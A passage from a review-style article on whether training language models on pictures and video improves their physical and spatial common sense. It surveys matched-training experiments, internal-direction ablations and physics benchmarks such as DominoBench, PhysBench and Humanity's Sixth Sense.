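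The researchers gave 148,020 of these questions to seven pairs of models. The vision-language model did better in six pairs, although it saw no pictures during the test. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did equally well. The two models in each pair also organised the words in nearly the same way internally, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.99.

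The difference appeared when a model had to apply a category to a scene. The researchers examined one pair, Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, and reduced each model's internal state at the end of each question to two numbers. A straight line could then separate questions that named a right category from those that named a wrong one, and it did so more cleanly in the vision-language model. That model also did better on categories whose members look alike, such as equines. The link between visual similarity and performance was weaker and not statistically significant in the text-only model.

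This resembles the trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where a model can state that ice melts but does the arithmetic anyway. If image training helps models use such facts when they are relevant, a test that asks for the facts directly would miss the benefit. None of the studies in this group included the equivalent experiment with physical facts.

Another, simpler explanation for the result is that vision-language models get a lot of practice at answering questions about what a scene contains, which might help even when the scene is described in words. To check that the models hadn't memorised the answers, Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions, and most models then scored close to chance. That check doesn't rule out a benefit from practice with similar questions.

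### Adding pictures to a written question

Several researchers have tried finding or generating a picture to go with each written question they give a language model, much as people sometimes imagine a situation before answering a question about it. Z-LaVI, a system from 2022, does this without further training. It made little difference to the text-only model OPT-30B on four tests of school science, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.4.

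Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, added training. Their system, IMAGINE, generates a picture from the question and scores each answer in two ways. One score measures how natural the answer is as text, and the other how well it fits the picture. The system converts the scores to probabilities and combines them as

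(1 − λ) × *P*(answer from text) + λ × *P*(answer from picture)

where λ sets how much the picture counts. The researchers used the best value of λ for each test.

On PIQA, IMAGINE scored 81.4% with generated pictures and 81.3% with pictures retrieved from a collection. The best earlier text-only method using the same language model, DeBERTa, scored 80.3%. The gain of about one point may not come from the pictures, because IMAGINE had also trained on hundreds of thousands of extra questions. When tested with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2, an earlier version of IMAGINE did worse on PIQA than a text-only method that shared much of its training material, scoring 72.3% against 73.2% with RoBERTa and 58.9% against 68.2% with GPT-2.

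Yang and Silberer had already found that adding pictures to written questions could lower a model's accuracy. UNITER had learned about parts from images during training, but its accuracy fell from 70.9% to 63.0% on parts and from 61.5% to 57.4% on locations when the questions came with retrieved pictures. Another model, ViLBERT, did about five points better with random pictures than with the retrieved ones.

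A picture generated from the question is also of limited use for cause and effect. Suppose the question is what happens when someone bumps a table that has a glass overhanging its edge. The picture can show the glass before the bump, but the question already describes that. To show the glass afterwards, the image generator would have to predict the result correctly.

### More than pictures changed

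The modern pairs, such as Vicuna and LLaVA, are flawed comparisons because the vision-language model received more text and further tuning besides pictures. The added text includes captions, as well as questions and answers about the pictures. Yang and colleagues note that the last stage of training Qwen2-VL also included written dialogue. Any of this could change how the model answers a question in words.

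These other effects can be larger than the gains researchers attribute to images. In Yang and Silberer's study, training on captions without pictures raised BERT's score on locations by 11 points and lowered its score on categories by 9. Extra training can therefore make a model forget some things as it learns others. A net gain of two points might mean that pictures added six points and forgetting removed four, or that the extra training added two and the pictures had no effect.

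One of the four PerceptualQA pairs shows how much instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, matters to the comparison. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, with the base version of Qwen2-7B, which is not. The base version scored 49.4% overall and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored 51.0%, a gain of 1.6 points. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, which scored 47.8%. Using that version instead raises the gain to 3.2 points and the average gain across the four pairs to 2.7 points.

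The choice of baseline affects the scores for individual senses even more. The vision-language model scored about two points higher than the base model on visual questions and one point higher on the other senses. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, it scored six points higher on visual questions and nearly four points lower on the other senses. The second comparison looks much more like an effect of training on pictures, but the vision-language model was also trained on text that neither version of Qwen2-7B was trained on. The comparisons that avoid this problem by giving a text-only model the same captions or transcripts all used small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters.

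## Training the same model with and without pictures

Matched training avoids the problem of extra text and tuning by comparing two models that differ only in whether they receive visual content. Any difference in their scores then comes from the pictures or from chance. This is expensive because both models must be trained from scratch. In 2026 researchers did it with much larger models than before, though these were still small by current standards.

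### Adding captioned pictures to the same amount of text

In July 2026 Wu and colleagues described models of six sizes that they had trained from scratch. The smallest uses 71 million parameters to process each token (such as a piece of a word or a patch of a picture), and the largest uses 3 billion. Every model read 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some also received 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated web pages.

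The largest model averaged 44.8% on 16 written tests when trained on text alone, and 46.0% when trained with the full 75 billion extra tokens as well. Its PIQA score fell from 78.4% to 77.8%. The text-only version scored higher on PIQA at all six sizes, but never by more than about a dozen questions.

The extra data helped more with spatial questions. The largest model's score on the written mazes and maps of a test called SpatialEval rose from 36.0% to 41.4%. The gain varied unevenly with model size, from nine points at 590 million parameters to less than half a point at 874 million, although Wu and colleagues describe it as widening as models grow. It also depended on when the models were tested, because the largest text-only model scored 40.3% shortly before the end of its training and then fell to 36.0%.

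The extra data also contained words, which could have produced these gains without the pictures. The same problem affects an estimate of training compute by Wu and colleagues. Adding 75 billion tokens to 250 billion increases training compute by about 30%. If the added data did not help a model predict ordinary text, matching a text-only model's loss would take the full 30% more compute. They estimated that it would take only 17% more. So the added data did help the model predict ordinary text, but the words in captions and web pages might have done that with every picture removed.

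### Replacing the pictures with padding

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published an experiment that separates the effect of the pictures from that of the words. At each of the same six sizes, they compared two models trained on the full mixture of text and illustrated data. One model received each picture as a series of vectors, one for each patch. For the other, they replaced each vector with the same fixed padding vector, which contains no information about the picture.

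The models trained with and without pictures have the same architecture and settings. Suppose the training data include a photograph of a glass near the edge of a table, captioned "a glass of water on a wooden table". Both models receive this caption at the same point in training, after the same number of vectors, but only the model trained with pictures receives any information about the edge.

The researchers measured how much the pictures helped with

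gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

If the average loss is 2.00 with images and 2.12 with padding, the gap is 6%. A gap of zero means the images made no difference.

On words that came with pictures, the gap grew with the amount of computation. Taking the model size with the lowest loss at each budget, it rose from 3.4% at the smallest budget to 8.1% at the largest. The growth roughly follows

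gap ∝ *C*^0.256

where *C* is the computation spent on the illustrated data. Ten times as much computation therefore makes the gap about 1.8 times as large. The budgets covered only a 24-fold range, so the formula may not hold for much larger models.

This gap measures how well a model uses a picture it is given. A photograph of a red bus makes the words "red" and "bus" easier to predict, and a better-trained model benefits more from the photograph. On ordinary text without pictures, the gap stayed between −0.095% and +0.128% and averaged −0.006%, so having seen pictures made no measurable difference to how well the models predicted it. The saving in the July study therefore probably came from the captions and web pages rather than from the pictures.

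A model could learn some physical facts from pictures and still show a gap this close to zero. Suppose that one word in a thousand depends on a physical fact that people seldom write down, and that pictures cut the loss on that word from 1.2 to 0.36, as knowing the tumbler's material did in the earlier example. The average loss would then fall by only 0.00084. If the average loss is 2, that is a gap of 0.04%, well within the range the researchers found. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to ask the model about the facts themselves.

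### Physical questions

On PIQA, the largest model scored 77.8% when trained with images and 78.6% when trained with padding. Across the six sizes, the difference ranged from 0.8 points in favour of padding to 0.6 points in favour of images, and averaged 0.01 points. The largest pair were also tested at 13 checkpoints during training. The image-trained model scored higher at seven of them and the padding model at six.

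The image-trained model has the same scores in the July and October studies, so it is evidently the same model, and the two studies can be combined. At the largest size, neither the captions nor the pictures made a clear difference to PIQA scores, which were 78.4% with text alone, 78.6% with added captions and padding, and 77.8% with added captions and pictures.

Wu and colleagues report a gain in the common-sense category, where the largest model averaged 68.2% over four tests with images and 67.4% with padding. But all of this gain comes from SIQA, a test about social situations, and from a tiny difference on a test of completing descriptions of events. The image-trained model scored 63.0% on SIQA, compared with 58.7% for the model trained with padding, but it scored lower on PIQA and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to.

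SIQA also illustrates a weakness of the whole experiment. The researchers trained each model only once, starting from random values, and a model that starts with an advantage by chance on some kind of question may keep it throughout training. The largest image-trained model led in all 13 tests during training, but 13 tests of one pair of models are much weaker evidence than tests of 13 separate pairs would be. At three of the five smaller sizes, the padding model scored higher, once by almost three points.

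### Spatial questions in words

Pictures helped most clearly on spatial questions. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 text-only spatial tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, and had them write out their reasoning before answering. The largest model averaged 44.25% with images and 39.87% with padding across six groups of tests.

The table shows the largest pair's scores in percent. The last column shows the image-trained model's average lead, in percentage points, across the 13 times the researchers tested the pair during training.

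| Group | Typical task | Images, at the end | Padding, at the end | Lead at the end | Average lead during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | Work out where one object is relative to another | 44.0 | 41.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Localization | Identify or count objects by their positions | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Navigation | Follow a route | 44.6 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Geometry | Name a shape from its coordinates | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
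| Physical common sense | Choose between two solutions to a household problem | 61.2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Planning | Stack blocks into a tower | 27.6 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| All groups | | 44.3 | 39.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The final test overstates the benefit of training with pictures. The image-trained model led by 4.4 points overall at the end, more than twice its average lead during training, and in three of the groups it had almost no lead on average. The gains in localization and navigation are the best supported, because they lasted through training and the image-trained model also led at five of the six sizes, compared with only two in planning.

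The physical group contains a single test, PIQA-spatial, made up of 548 PIQA questions about how to use objects, what materials do, and what supports what. The image-trained model trailed the language-only model at five evaluations in a row, by 3.9 points at the last two, so an experiment that ended there would have suggested that pictures do harm. Over the final 25 billion tokens, the image-trained model's score rose from 51.4% to 61.2%, which put it 3.7 points ahead, or about 20 questions.

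PIQA-spatial is also a poor measure of physical knowledge in models this small. Even 61.2% is only 22% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while the same model scored 77.8% on the full PIQA, where it didn't have to write out its reasoning. The smallest image-trained model scored 12% on PIQA-spatial, far below chance, probably because it often failed to give either answer. The scores therefore depend partly on whether a model can write out its reasoning and finish with a usable answer.

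### Towers of blocks

The planning test involves some everyday physics. The model has to build a tower from separate blocks by writing a list of actions, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. A program carries out the list and accepts it only if every action is possible and the finished tower is correct.

One problem required a tower of ten blocks. In its first attempt, the largest padding model stacked three blocks, only the first in the right place, and stopped. The image-trained model stacked all nine blocks above the bottom one, working upward, and it solved the problem in all four attempts. Across all problems with five or more blocks, however, it succeeded only 16.6% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the padding model.

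The two models failed in different ways. Over 1,964 attempts, the padding model wrote 1,121 plans in which every action was possible but the tower came out wrong or unfinished, while the image-trained model wrote only 523. But the image-trained model wrote 882 plans containing an action that was impossible at that point, about twice the padding model's 427, and many of these involved picking up a covered block. It seems to have been better at keeping track of the goal than of which actions were possible. Part of the gap in impossible actions may be because the padding model often stopped early, and a short plan has fewer chances to break a rule.

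The models sometimes made similar mistakes even when they answered correctly. Wu and colleagues read the models' reasoning on eight spatial problems. Of the 27 answers accepted as correct, 13 had consistent reasoning and nine had reasoning with a serious error. One image-trained model changed a step down to a step right, put several objects in the wrong places, and still named the correct destination.

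### Removing a direction inside the model

If pictures do help with spatial questions in words, something inside the model should link the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a link in ten models from six families in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. (This is a different Zhang from the one who compared Oscar with BERT.) Their clearest result comes from Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that represents pictures and words as tokens in one vocabulary.

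The researchers averaged the vectors of Chameleon's word tokens and those of its picture tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to a length of 1, this gives a direction *v* that runs from pictures to words. While the model answered written questions, they changed its internal state *h* at one early layer to

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

This removes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. If *h* were a point on a map and *v* pointed east, this would set the point's east–west position to zero and keep its north–south position.

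Removing the direction lowered Chameleon's accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about whether a walker ends up back at the start after a series of steps and turns, but raised it by 5.6 points on questions about whether a logical expression is true or false. The researchers also removed 101 random directions for comparison, and none had as large a selective effect. In other models, removing such a direction also harmed performance on mental rotation, paper folding and seeing a scene from someone else's position.

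Zhang and colleagues then tested whether image training had created this dependence by removing the Chameleon direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of the same size. LLaMA's accuracy on the walking questions fell by only 2.0 points, and they conclude that image training created the dependence in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch instead of building it from LLaMA, so there is little reason to expect the direction to mean the same thing in both models. The researchers themselves found that such directions don't carry over between model families.

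Qwen's models allow a better comparison, because the vision-language versions start from the text-only ones. When Zhang and colleagues took a direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, spatial accuracy fell by 18.5 points more than accuracy on the logical questions. The text-only model must therefore have learned from text to rely on something along that direction. In a newer Qwen pair, removal made the text-only model slightly worse at all kinds of question, but made the vision-language model worse only at spatial ones. They therefore think image training strengthened a structure that text had already produced and made it more specific.

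One exception is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, where removing the direction barely affected the walking questions but did affect questions about coloured objects. Another is BAGEL, where removing it cut accuracy on school arithmetic problems by 53.6 points. Long problems that involve tracking changes also depended partly on the same direction, even when they weren't spatial.

Removing a direction can show that a model relies on it, but not that image training made the model better at the tasks. A text-only model might solve the same problems just as well by other means. The tasks were about positions, routes and shapes, so the results also don't show whether the models use anything similar to judge what will fall or break.

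### Adding video without words

The experiments by Wu and colleagues used still pictures and never required a model to predict one, so they don't test the view that models must learn from motion. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The team, whose senior members include LeCun, trained models from scratch on text and raw video to predict the next words and frames. To predict a frame, a model learns to turn random noise into the image encoder's representation of that frame.

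Raw video has no captions, so it adds visual content without adding words. The researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text alone and another on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video. They compared the models' perplexity on new text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

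On web text, the model also trained on video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. On a second collection of writing, less like the training text, its perplexity was slightly higher. Captioned pictures raised perplexity on both collections, and on the second they raised it more than video did. Tong and colleagues suspect that the wording of the captions caused this, not the pictures. They measured how far three sets of captions differed from the web text, and the two that differed more also worsened text prediction more. If they are right, some comparisons between finished models understate what pictures contribute, because the captions made the models slightly worse at ordinary language.

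Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data helped the models generate better images, but adding visual data to a fixed amount of text hardly changed how well they predicted words. The images in these tests had to match written descriptions, so a better understanding of the descriptions would account for much of the improvement.

Video did teach the models something about how scenes change. In one experiment, a model predicted what a robot's camera would see after a given movement, and the researchers used its predictions to plan routes. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings alone. In another experiment, with 200 billion training tokens, the model came close to its best performance when robot recordings made up only about 1% of the data. These results support the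 idea that a model can learn about movement in general by watching video, at least when the camera is what moves.

We still don't know whether that knowledge reaches a model's written answers. Tong and colleagues measured the effect on language only by perplexity, which could easily miss a gain on a few physical facts, and they didn't give the models a written test like PIQA. The models also saw only one frame of video per second, which is too few to capture many physical events. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, so the models would usually see it on the table in one frame and broken in the next.

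### Learning from as little text as a child

According to the weaker version of the view that text leaves things out, pictures are a quicker way to learn facts for which text contains little evidence. If so, pictures should help most when a model has read very little. Such a model is comparable to a young child, who hears only about a million sentences in the first three years.

In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million pictures with captions totaling 100,000 to 50 million tokens. Some models received only the captions, and others received the pictures too. A third kind received each picture with one word of its caption at a time, so it could learn to link words to pictures but not which words occur together. In the main experiments, the researchers trained four copies of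 each model from different random starting values, so their results depend less on chance than those of Wu and colleagues.

The tests measured whether the models had learned which words people consider related, and features of the things that words name, such as that apples are edible. With little data, models that learned single words from pictures did better on both than models trained only on captions. With 50 million tokens, the caption-only models did as well or better. Models given both pictures and full captions did little better than models given captions alone. When the models had whole sentences, they apparently made little use of the pictures.

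The effect of pictures also depended on the kind of word. Pictures helped with concrete nouns, but models trained with them did worse on a test of verbs than models trained on captions alone. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that still pictures contain very little information about actions. If so, still pictures may also teach models little about cause and effect, which people mostly describe with verbs such as "spill", "tip" and "break".

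Another test measures something close to physical common sense. The researchers took real sentences such as "Wear your shoes" and changed a word to make them implausible, as in "Eat your shoes". They checked which version each model gave a higher probability. None of the models trained with pictures did better than its text-only counterpart, and some did worse.

A later study used a similar amount of data, but its results point the other way. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, trained two small models for BabyLM, a competition that limits training data to 100 million words. One was trained on 50 million words of text, and the other on the same text plus 50 million words of captions with their pictures.

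The text-only model did slightly better on grammar, with a best score of 74.8% against 73.8%. But on EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which tests knowledge of physical, spatial, social and other relations, the image-trained model was clearly ahead for much of training. It also did better on a test of keeping track of things as they change. Takmaz and colleagues then tried to combine the strengths of the two models by averaging their parameters. An average weighted 30% to the text-only model and 70% to the image-trained one recovered some of the grammar performance that the image-trained model had lost late in training, but they did not test the averaged models on EWoK.

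The EWoK result is the most encouraging in this group for training with pictures, because the test includes physical knowledge and the questions are in words, but it is also the least controlled. The model that did better had read twice as much text. Some of the added text was long descriptions of scenes, which Takmaz and colleagues suggest may explain the lead. They report an average over all of EWoK, so the gain may be in social or spatial knowledge rather than physical knowledge. A third model, trained on the same captions without the pictures, could show whether the added text explains the lead. The researchers already pair ordinary text with a plain black image during training, so they could easily do the same with the captions.

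## How models do when they must look at the scene

Training on pictures lets a model look at a scene, even if it adds little to the model's written answers. Everyday scenes don't come with written descriptions. A model helping in a kitchen would have to detect that a glass overhangs the edge of a table, then predict what will happen if someone bumps the table.

### The same problem in words and in a picture

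The cleanest way to measure how much having to look hurts a model's performance is to give it the same problem as text and as a picture. SpatialEval, the test with the mazes and maps, which Jiayu Wang and colleagues published in 2024, poses its questions as text, as a picture, or as both. SEAM, from 2025, uses subjects that already have two notations, such as chess positions and music. Models often did better with text than with the equivalent picture on both tests, and on SpatialEval adding a picture helped little when the model already had a full description. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-32B solved the grid puzzles less often with a picture. But none of these tests involves anything falling, spilling or breaking, and most of the models are now old.

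*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) made the comparison with physical events and current models. Each of its 854 problems is a drawing of ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, seen from the side on a visible grid. Person A pushes a ball, which sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, and the model must identify who dies. Under the rules, a person dies if any moving object touches them. A physics simulator determines the correct answers.

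The problems come in pairs of drawings that differ in one measurement, which decides whether one person survives. In one pair, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw whose spikes hang over a person called C. The counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide in one drawing and 1.5 in the other. The ball outweighs the smaller counterweight, so the spikes hit C, but the larger counterweight holds the seesaw still and C survives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly predicted C's fate in both drawings. A model that gives the same answer for both is right about C in one of the two, so chance accuracy for C is 50%.

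Ferrara also replaced the drawings with text that lists each object's shape, material and exact position. In separate runs, the models received hints. One hint points to the deciding step, such as considering whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight. A fuller hint gives the calculation and the quantities it needs, but not the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems, in a subset of 124, on which each of three Anthropic models was right about the person whose fate changes.

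| Model | Input | No hint | Pointer to the deciding step | Calculation set out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Picture | 59 | 65 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Exact text | 64 | 68 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Picture | 58 | 73 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Exact text | 60 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Picture | 57 | 59 | 82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Exact text | 60 | 61 | 79 |

Without hints, the models did two to five points better from text than from drawings. Five points is about six problems out of 124, which could easily be luck, so there is no clear sign that these models do much worse with drawings. That differs from the older results, but it doesn't prove that the models read the drawings well. A model that can't work out whether a seesaw will tip won't do better if it is told the exact width of the counterweight. Ferrara's text is also a list of coordinates, which may be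 harder to use than a description a person would write.

### Close calls

On the full set of drawings, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra did best without hints. Each was right 75% of the time about the person whose fate changes, compared with 61% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol got everyone's fate right in both drawings of a pair 40% of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so 16% of the time. The four Anthropic models that answered every problem gave identical answers for the two drawings in 50% to 69% of pairs. They were also overconfident. When they put the chance that the person whose fate changes would die at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, they were right only 59% to 63% of the time.

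These low scores are weak evidence about physical common sense, because Ferrara built every pair around a tipping point. Someone looking at the seesaw would probably have to calculate too, and Ferrara didn't test any human participants. A seesaw with a pebble on one side and a boulder on the other would test something closer to the everyday skill. The four Anthropic models were right 85% to 90% of the time about the drawn people whose fate was the same in both drawings.

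### What models scored in 2025

Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysBench*, tested a much wider range of physical knowledge. Their 10,002 questions each have four options and come with pictures, videos or both. They fall into four domains:

- the properties of objects, such as which of two balls is more elastic
- relationships between objects, such as which is closest to the camera
- the scene as a whole, including its light, its temperature and the camera's viewpoint
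- dynamics, such as which can a thrown ball will probably land in

On PhysBench, people scored 95.9% and GPT-4o, the best of the 75 models, scored 49.5%. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 94% and 33%. GPT-4o scored 64.8% on relationships and 56.9% on properties, but only 47.0% on dynamics and 30.2% on scenes, where guessing would score 25%. Many of the scene questions are about how the light or the camera has moved, so a low total score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is bad at predicting what objects will do.

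Newer models have scored higher than the 2025 result. *OmniFysics* (2026) reports 64.4% for GPT-5, or 53% after correction for guessing, and 47.2% for a model with only 3 billion parameters, almost as much as GPT-4o. GPT-5 was still 31 points behind people, but it is several versions behind OpenAI's current models, so its score probably understates what the best models can do now.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (June 2025), Gao, Pi and colleagues tried to test seeing separately from predicting. They used six simulators to make more than 100,000 questions. Some ask about details of the scene, such as an object's position or speed. Others give the model a scene and an action and ask it to pick what comes next. The researchers made the wrong options by running the simulator with a different action or starting scene, so these options often look very similar to the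 right one.

Qwen2-VL, with 72 billion parameters, had the best averages in the main comparison, at 67.7% on seeing and 47.5% on predicting. Its scores varied widely between tasks. In one simulator, it scored 95.3% on dropped objects but did little better than guessing on pushed ones. In another simulator, it scored 59.2% on dropped objects. A model that had learned how things fall should do well in both, unless the second simulator's scenes are harder to make out or its falls are more complicated.

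The models did worst when several things happened at once or in sequence. One set of questions combines collisions, such as two balls hitting a third from different directions. The best model got 40.2% of these right, compared with 84.0% for people. On questions that required several steps of movement through a building, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 90.0% for people.

Gao and colleagues then tested models that were new at the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on smaller samples of 100 questions per task. Scores on collisions and sliding objects in one simulator rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. On comparing the sizes of objects, the new models scored 92–100%, at least as well as people. The researchers saw little progress on combined events. Half a year later, *WorldBench* (2026) also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on physics in video. It scored 49.7%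 on that benchmark's written questions, the best of the models tested but not far above chance.

### What people see at a glance

In October 2026, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues) tested models on judgments that people make quickly, without calculating. It used 288 questions about pictures and 234 about videos. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars, and another is about the physical outcome when someone switches a track by hand. Other questions cover social situations and abstract patterns. Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a list of required points.

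The questions could not require specialist knowledge or calculation. The writers also had to avoid questions that a person could answer just by zooming in, since these would test eyesight more than judgment. Reviewers kept 522 of the 3,466 questions the writers produced.

The table shows scores in percent, each model at the highest setting that the researchers used in their main test.

| | All questions | Time and causes | Physical and spatial |
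|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 46.6 | 55.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30.0 | 38.6 | 26.3 |

The gap between people and models is large, but the researchers widened it somewhat by keeping only questions whose answers the reviewers agreed on unanimously, which favours questions that people find easy. Still, the twenty people who took the test had to write free answers, as the models did, and they were right 85.7% of the time even when they said they were unsure.

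GPT-5.6-Sol did very well on textbook physics but scored only 26.3% on the physical and spatial questions here. The two kinds of test differ in too many ways to show whether the low score comes from misperceiving the scene or from weak common sense.

Models are also improving quickly on this test, with GPT-6-Astra scoring more than 23 points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol. The results don't include the Gemini 4 models or Claude Fable 5.2, which Ferrara tested a month later. On Ferrara's subset of 124 drawings, Gemini 4 Argon was right about the person whose fate changes 71% of the time and Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time, close to GPT-6-Astra's 70% and ahead of Opus 5.5's 59%.

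A model with a higher total score can still do worse on some kinds of questions. On a small group of questions about what is within reach, GPT-6-Astra scored 22%, while Opus 5.5 scored 59%. More reasoning doesn't always help either. When the researchers raised GPT-6-Astra's reasoning effort by one level, its score on questions about what had happened before a scene fell from 64% to 50%, although this group is also small enough for luck to matter.

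### Three places to go wrong

To predict what will happen when an overhanging glass is bumped, a model has to see in the scene that the glass overhangs and roughly how far. It also has to know the rule for when such an object tips. Finally, it has to work out the sequence of events after the bump, in which the glass tips, falls and hits the floor.

If a model must get all three right, and success at one doesn't depend on success at another, its chance of a correct prediction is

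*P* = *r* × *k* × *c*

where *r* is the chance of reading the scene correctly, *k* the chance of knowing the rule and *c* the chance of carrying the prediction forward correctly. Suppose *r* is 0.6, *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, so that the model is right 27% of the time without guessing. If someone tells it exactly what is in the scene, *r* becomes 1 and the score rises to 45%. If someone instead does the carrying forward, the score rises to 54%. With both kinds of help it reaches 90%. Together they add 63 points, far more than the 18 and 27 they add separately.

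An experiment that gives the model the correct result of only one step can therefore make that step look unimportant. If *c* were 0.05 instead of 0.5, a perfect description of the scene would raise the score by less than two points, even though the model misreads 40% of scenes.

### Reading the scene

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture doesn't show directly, such as a hidden quantity or what had just happened. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had identified correctly. On questions about what would happen next, the most common mistake was misjudging which way something was facing. On questions about whether something fits or would work, 62% of the errors involved size.

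Chow and colleagues had experts do something similar for 500 PhysBench questions. They attributed 37% of GPT-4o's errors to perception and 34% to missing knowledge. These labels identify a mistake in an answer but don't show that the model would have been right without it, because a model that misjudges the size of a glass might also get the physics wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested this more directly. They limited the questions about objects colliding, sliding and dropping to scenes where all the models had correctly answered every relevant question about what was there. Scores rose by only one to four points for sliding and dropping, and changed by about a point or less for collisions. They should have risen sharply if misreading the scenes caused most of the wrong predictions.

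This is the best evidence that those models had trouble with more than reading the scene. One weakness is that a model can correctly say that a ball is moving left without knowing its speed or angle well enough to predict a collision. Gao and colleagues found that the models were good at detecting large differences in size and speed but poor at detecting small ones. Some tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones.

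Guo and colleagues also ran some models inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model use tools to inspect a picture more closely. On 388 of the questions, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%, while GPT-6-Astra reached 59.3%, the highest score. Opus 5 also did about 15 times as much reasoning per question with the tools, but more reasoning effort without tools had helped models much less, so closer inspection evidently recovers some of what they miss.

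Across the four combinations of model and program, failures caused by overlooking a decisive clue fell from 154 to 110. Failures caused by mistaking overlap in the picture for real alignment in depth hardly changed, from 102 to 101. For example, a post in the background may seem to touch a car in front of it, and enlarging the picture doesn't show how far apart they are.

A tool that estimates how far away things are may help more. Chow and colleagues built PhysAgent, which gives a vision-language model the results of three other vision programs, including one that estimates distance. It also supplies written rules for the kind of question, such as that a shadow moves in the opposite direction to the light. With this help, GPT-4o's score on relationships between objects rose from 64.8% to 84.2%, compared with 70.5% when it was instead asked to reason step by step.

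However, PhysAgent raised GPT-4o's score on dynamics by only about four points, to 51.3%. A list of rules and better information about the scene helped much more with questions about where things are than with questions about what will happen. Since PhysAgent supplied both at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Putting the scene into words did not solve the problem either. A method that had GPT-4o reason purely in language lowered its score on dynamics from 46.9% to 33.6%, although captions had helped in the experiment by Weng and colleagues. It is harder to describe a liquid's movement than an object's position without losing the detail that decides the answer.

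The best models now do better on video questions when they receive more frames. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 10 frames to 500, GPT-6-Astra gained 17.9 points on these questions. Earlier, Chow and colleagues found that three freely available models did no better with more frames, and sometimes did worse.

Models are still particularly weak at measuring things in a scene. On the benchmark *TriPhysBench* (November 2026), five of six models did worse on problems that depend on measurements than on problems that depend on physical knowledge. The difference was 17.4 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the best overall score at about 50%. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *QuantiPhy* that models asked for exact physical quantities often give plausible but numerically wrong answers, because they rely more on remembered facts than on the video.

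### Knowing the rule and carrying it forward

In Ferrara's experiment, pointing out the deciding step raised Opus 5.5's score from 59% to 65%, and setting out the calculation raised it to 91%. So overlooking the deciding step wasn't the model's main problem. Pointing out the step helped Sonnet 5.5 more, by 15 points, but Sonnet also needed the calculation to reach 86%.

Ferrara concludes that the models fail at the quantitative step, getting from the picture to the number that decides the outcome. That is fair, but this step involves both reading the picture and knowing how to work out the number. The fuller hint supplies a method and its values, including some that a still drawing can't show, such as the ball's speed when it reaches a ledge. Without the hint, a model would have to estimate that speed from the slope and the stated rules, and it could get the estimate wrong even if it knew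 the method. Testing a hint with the method but no values would show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the values.

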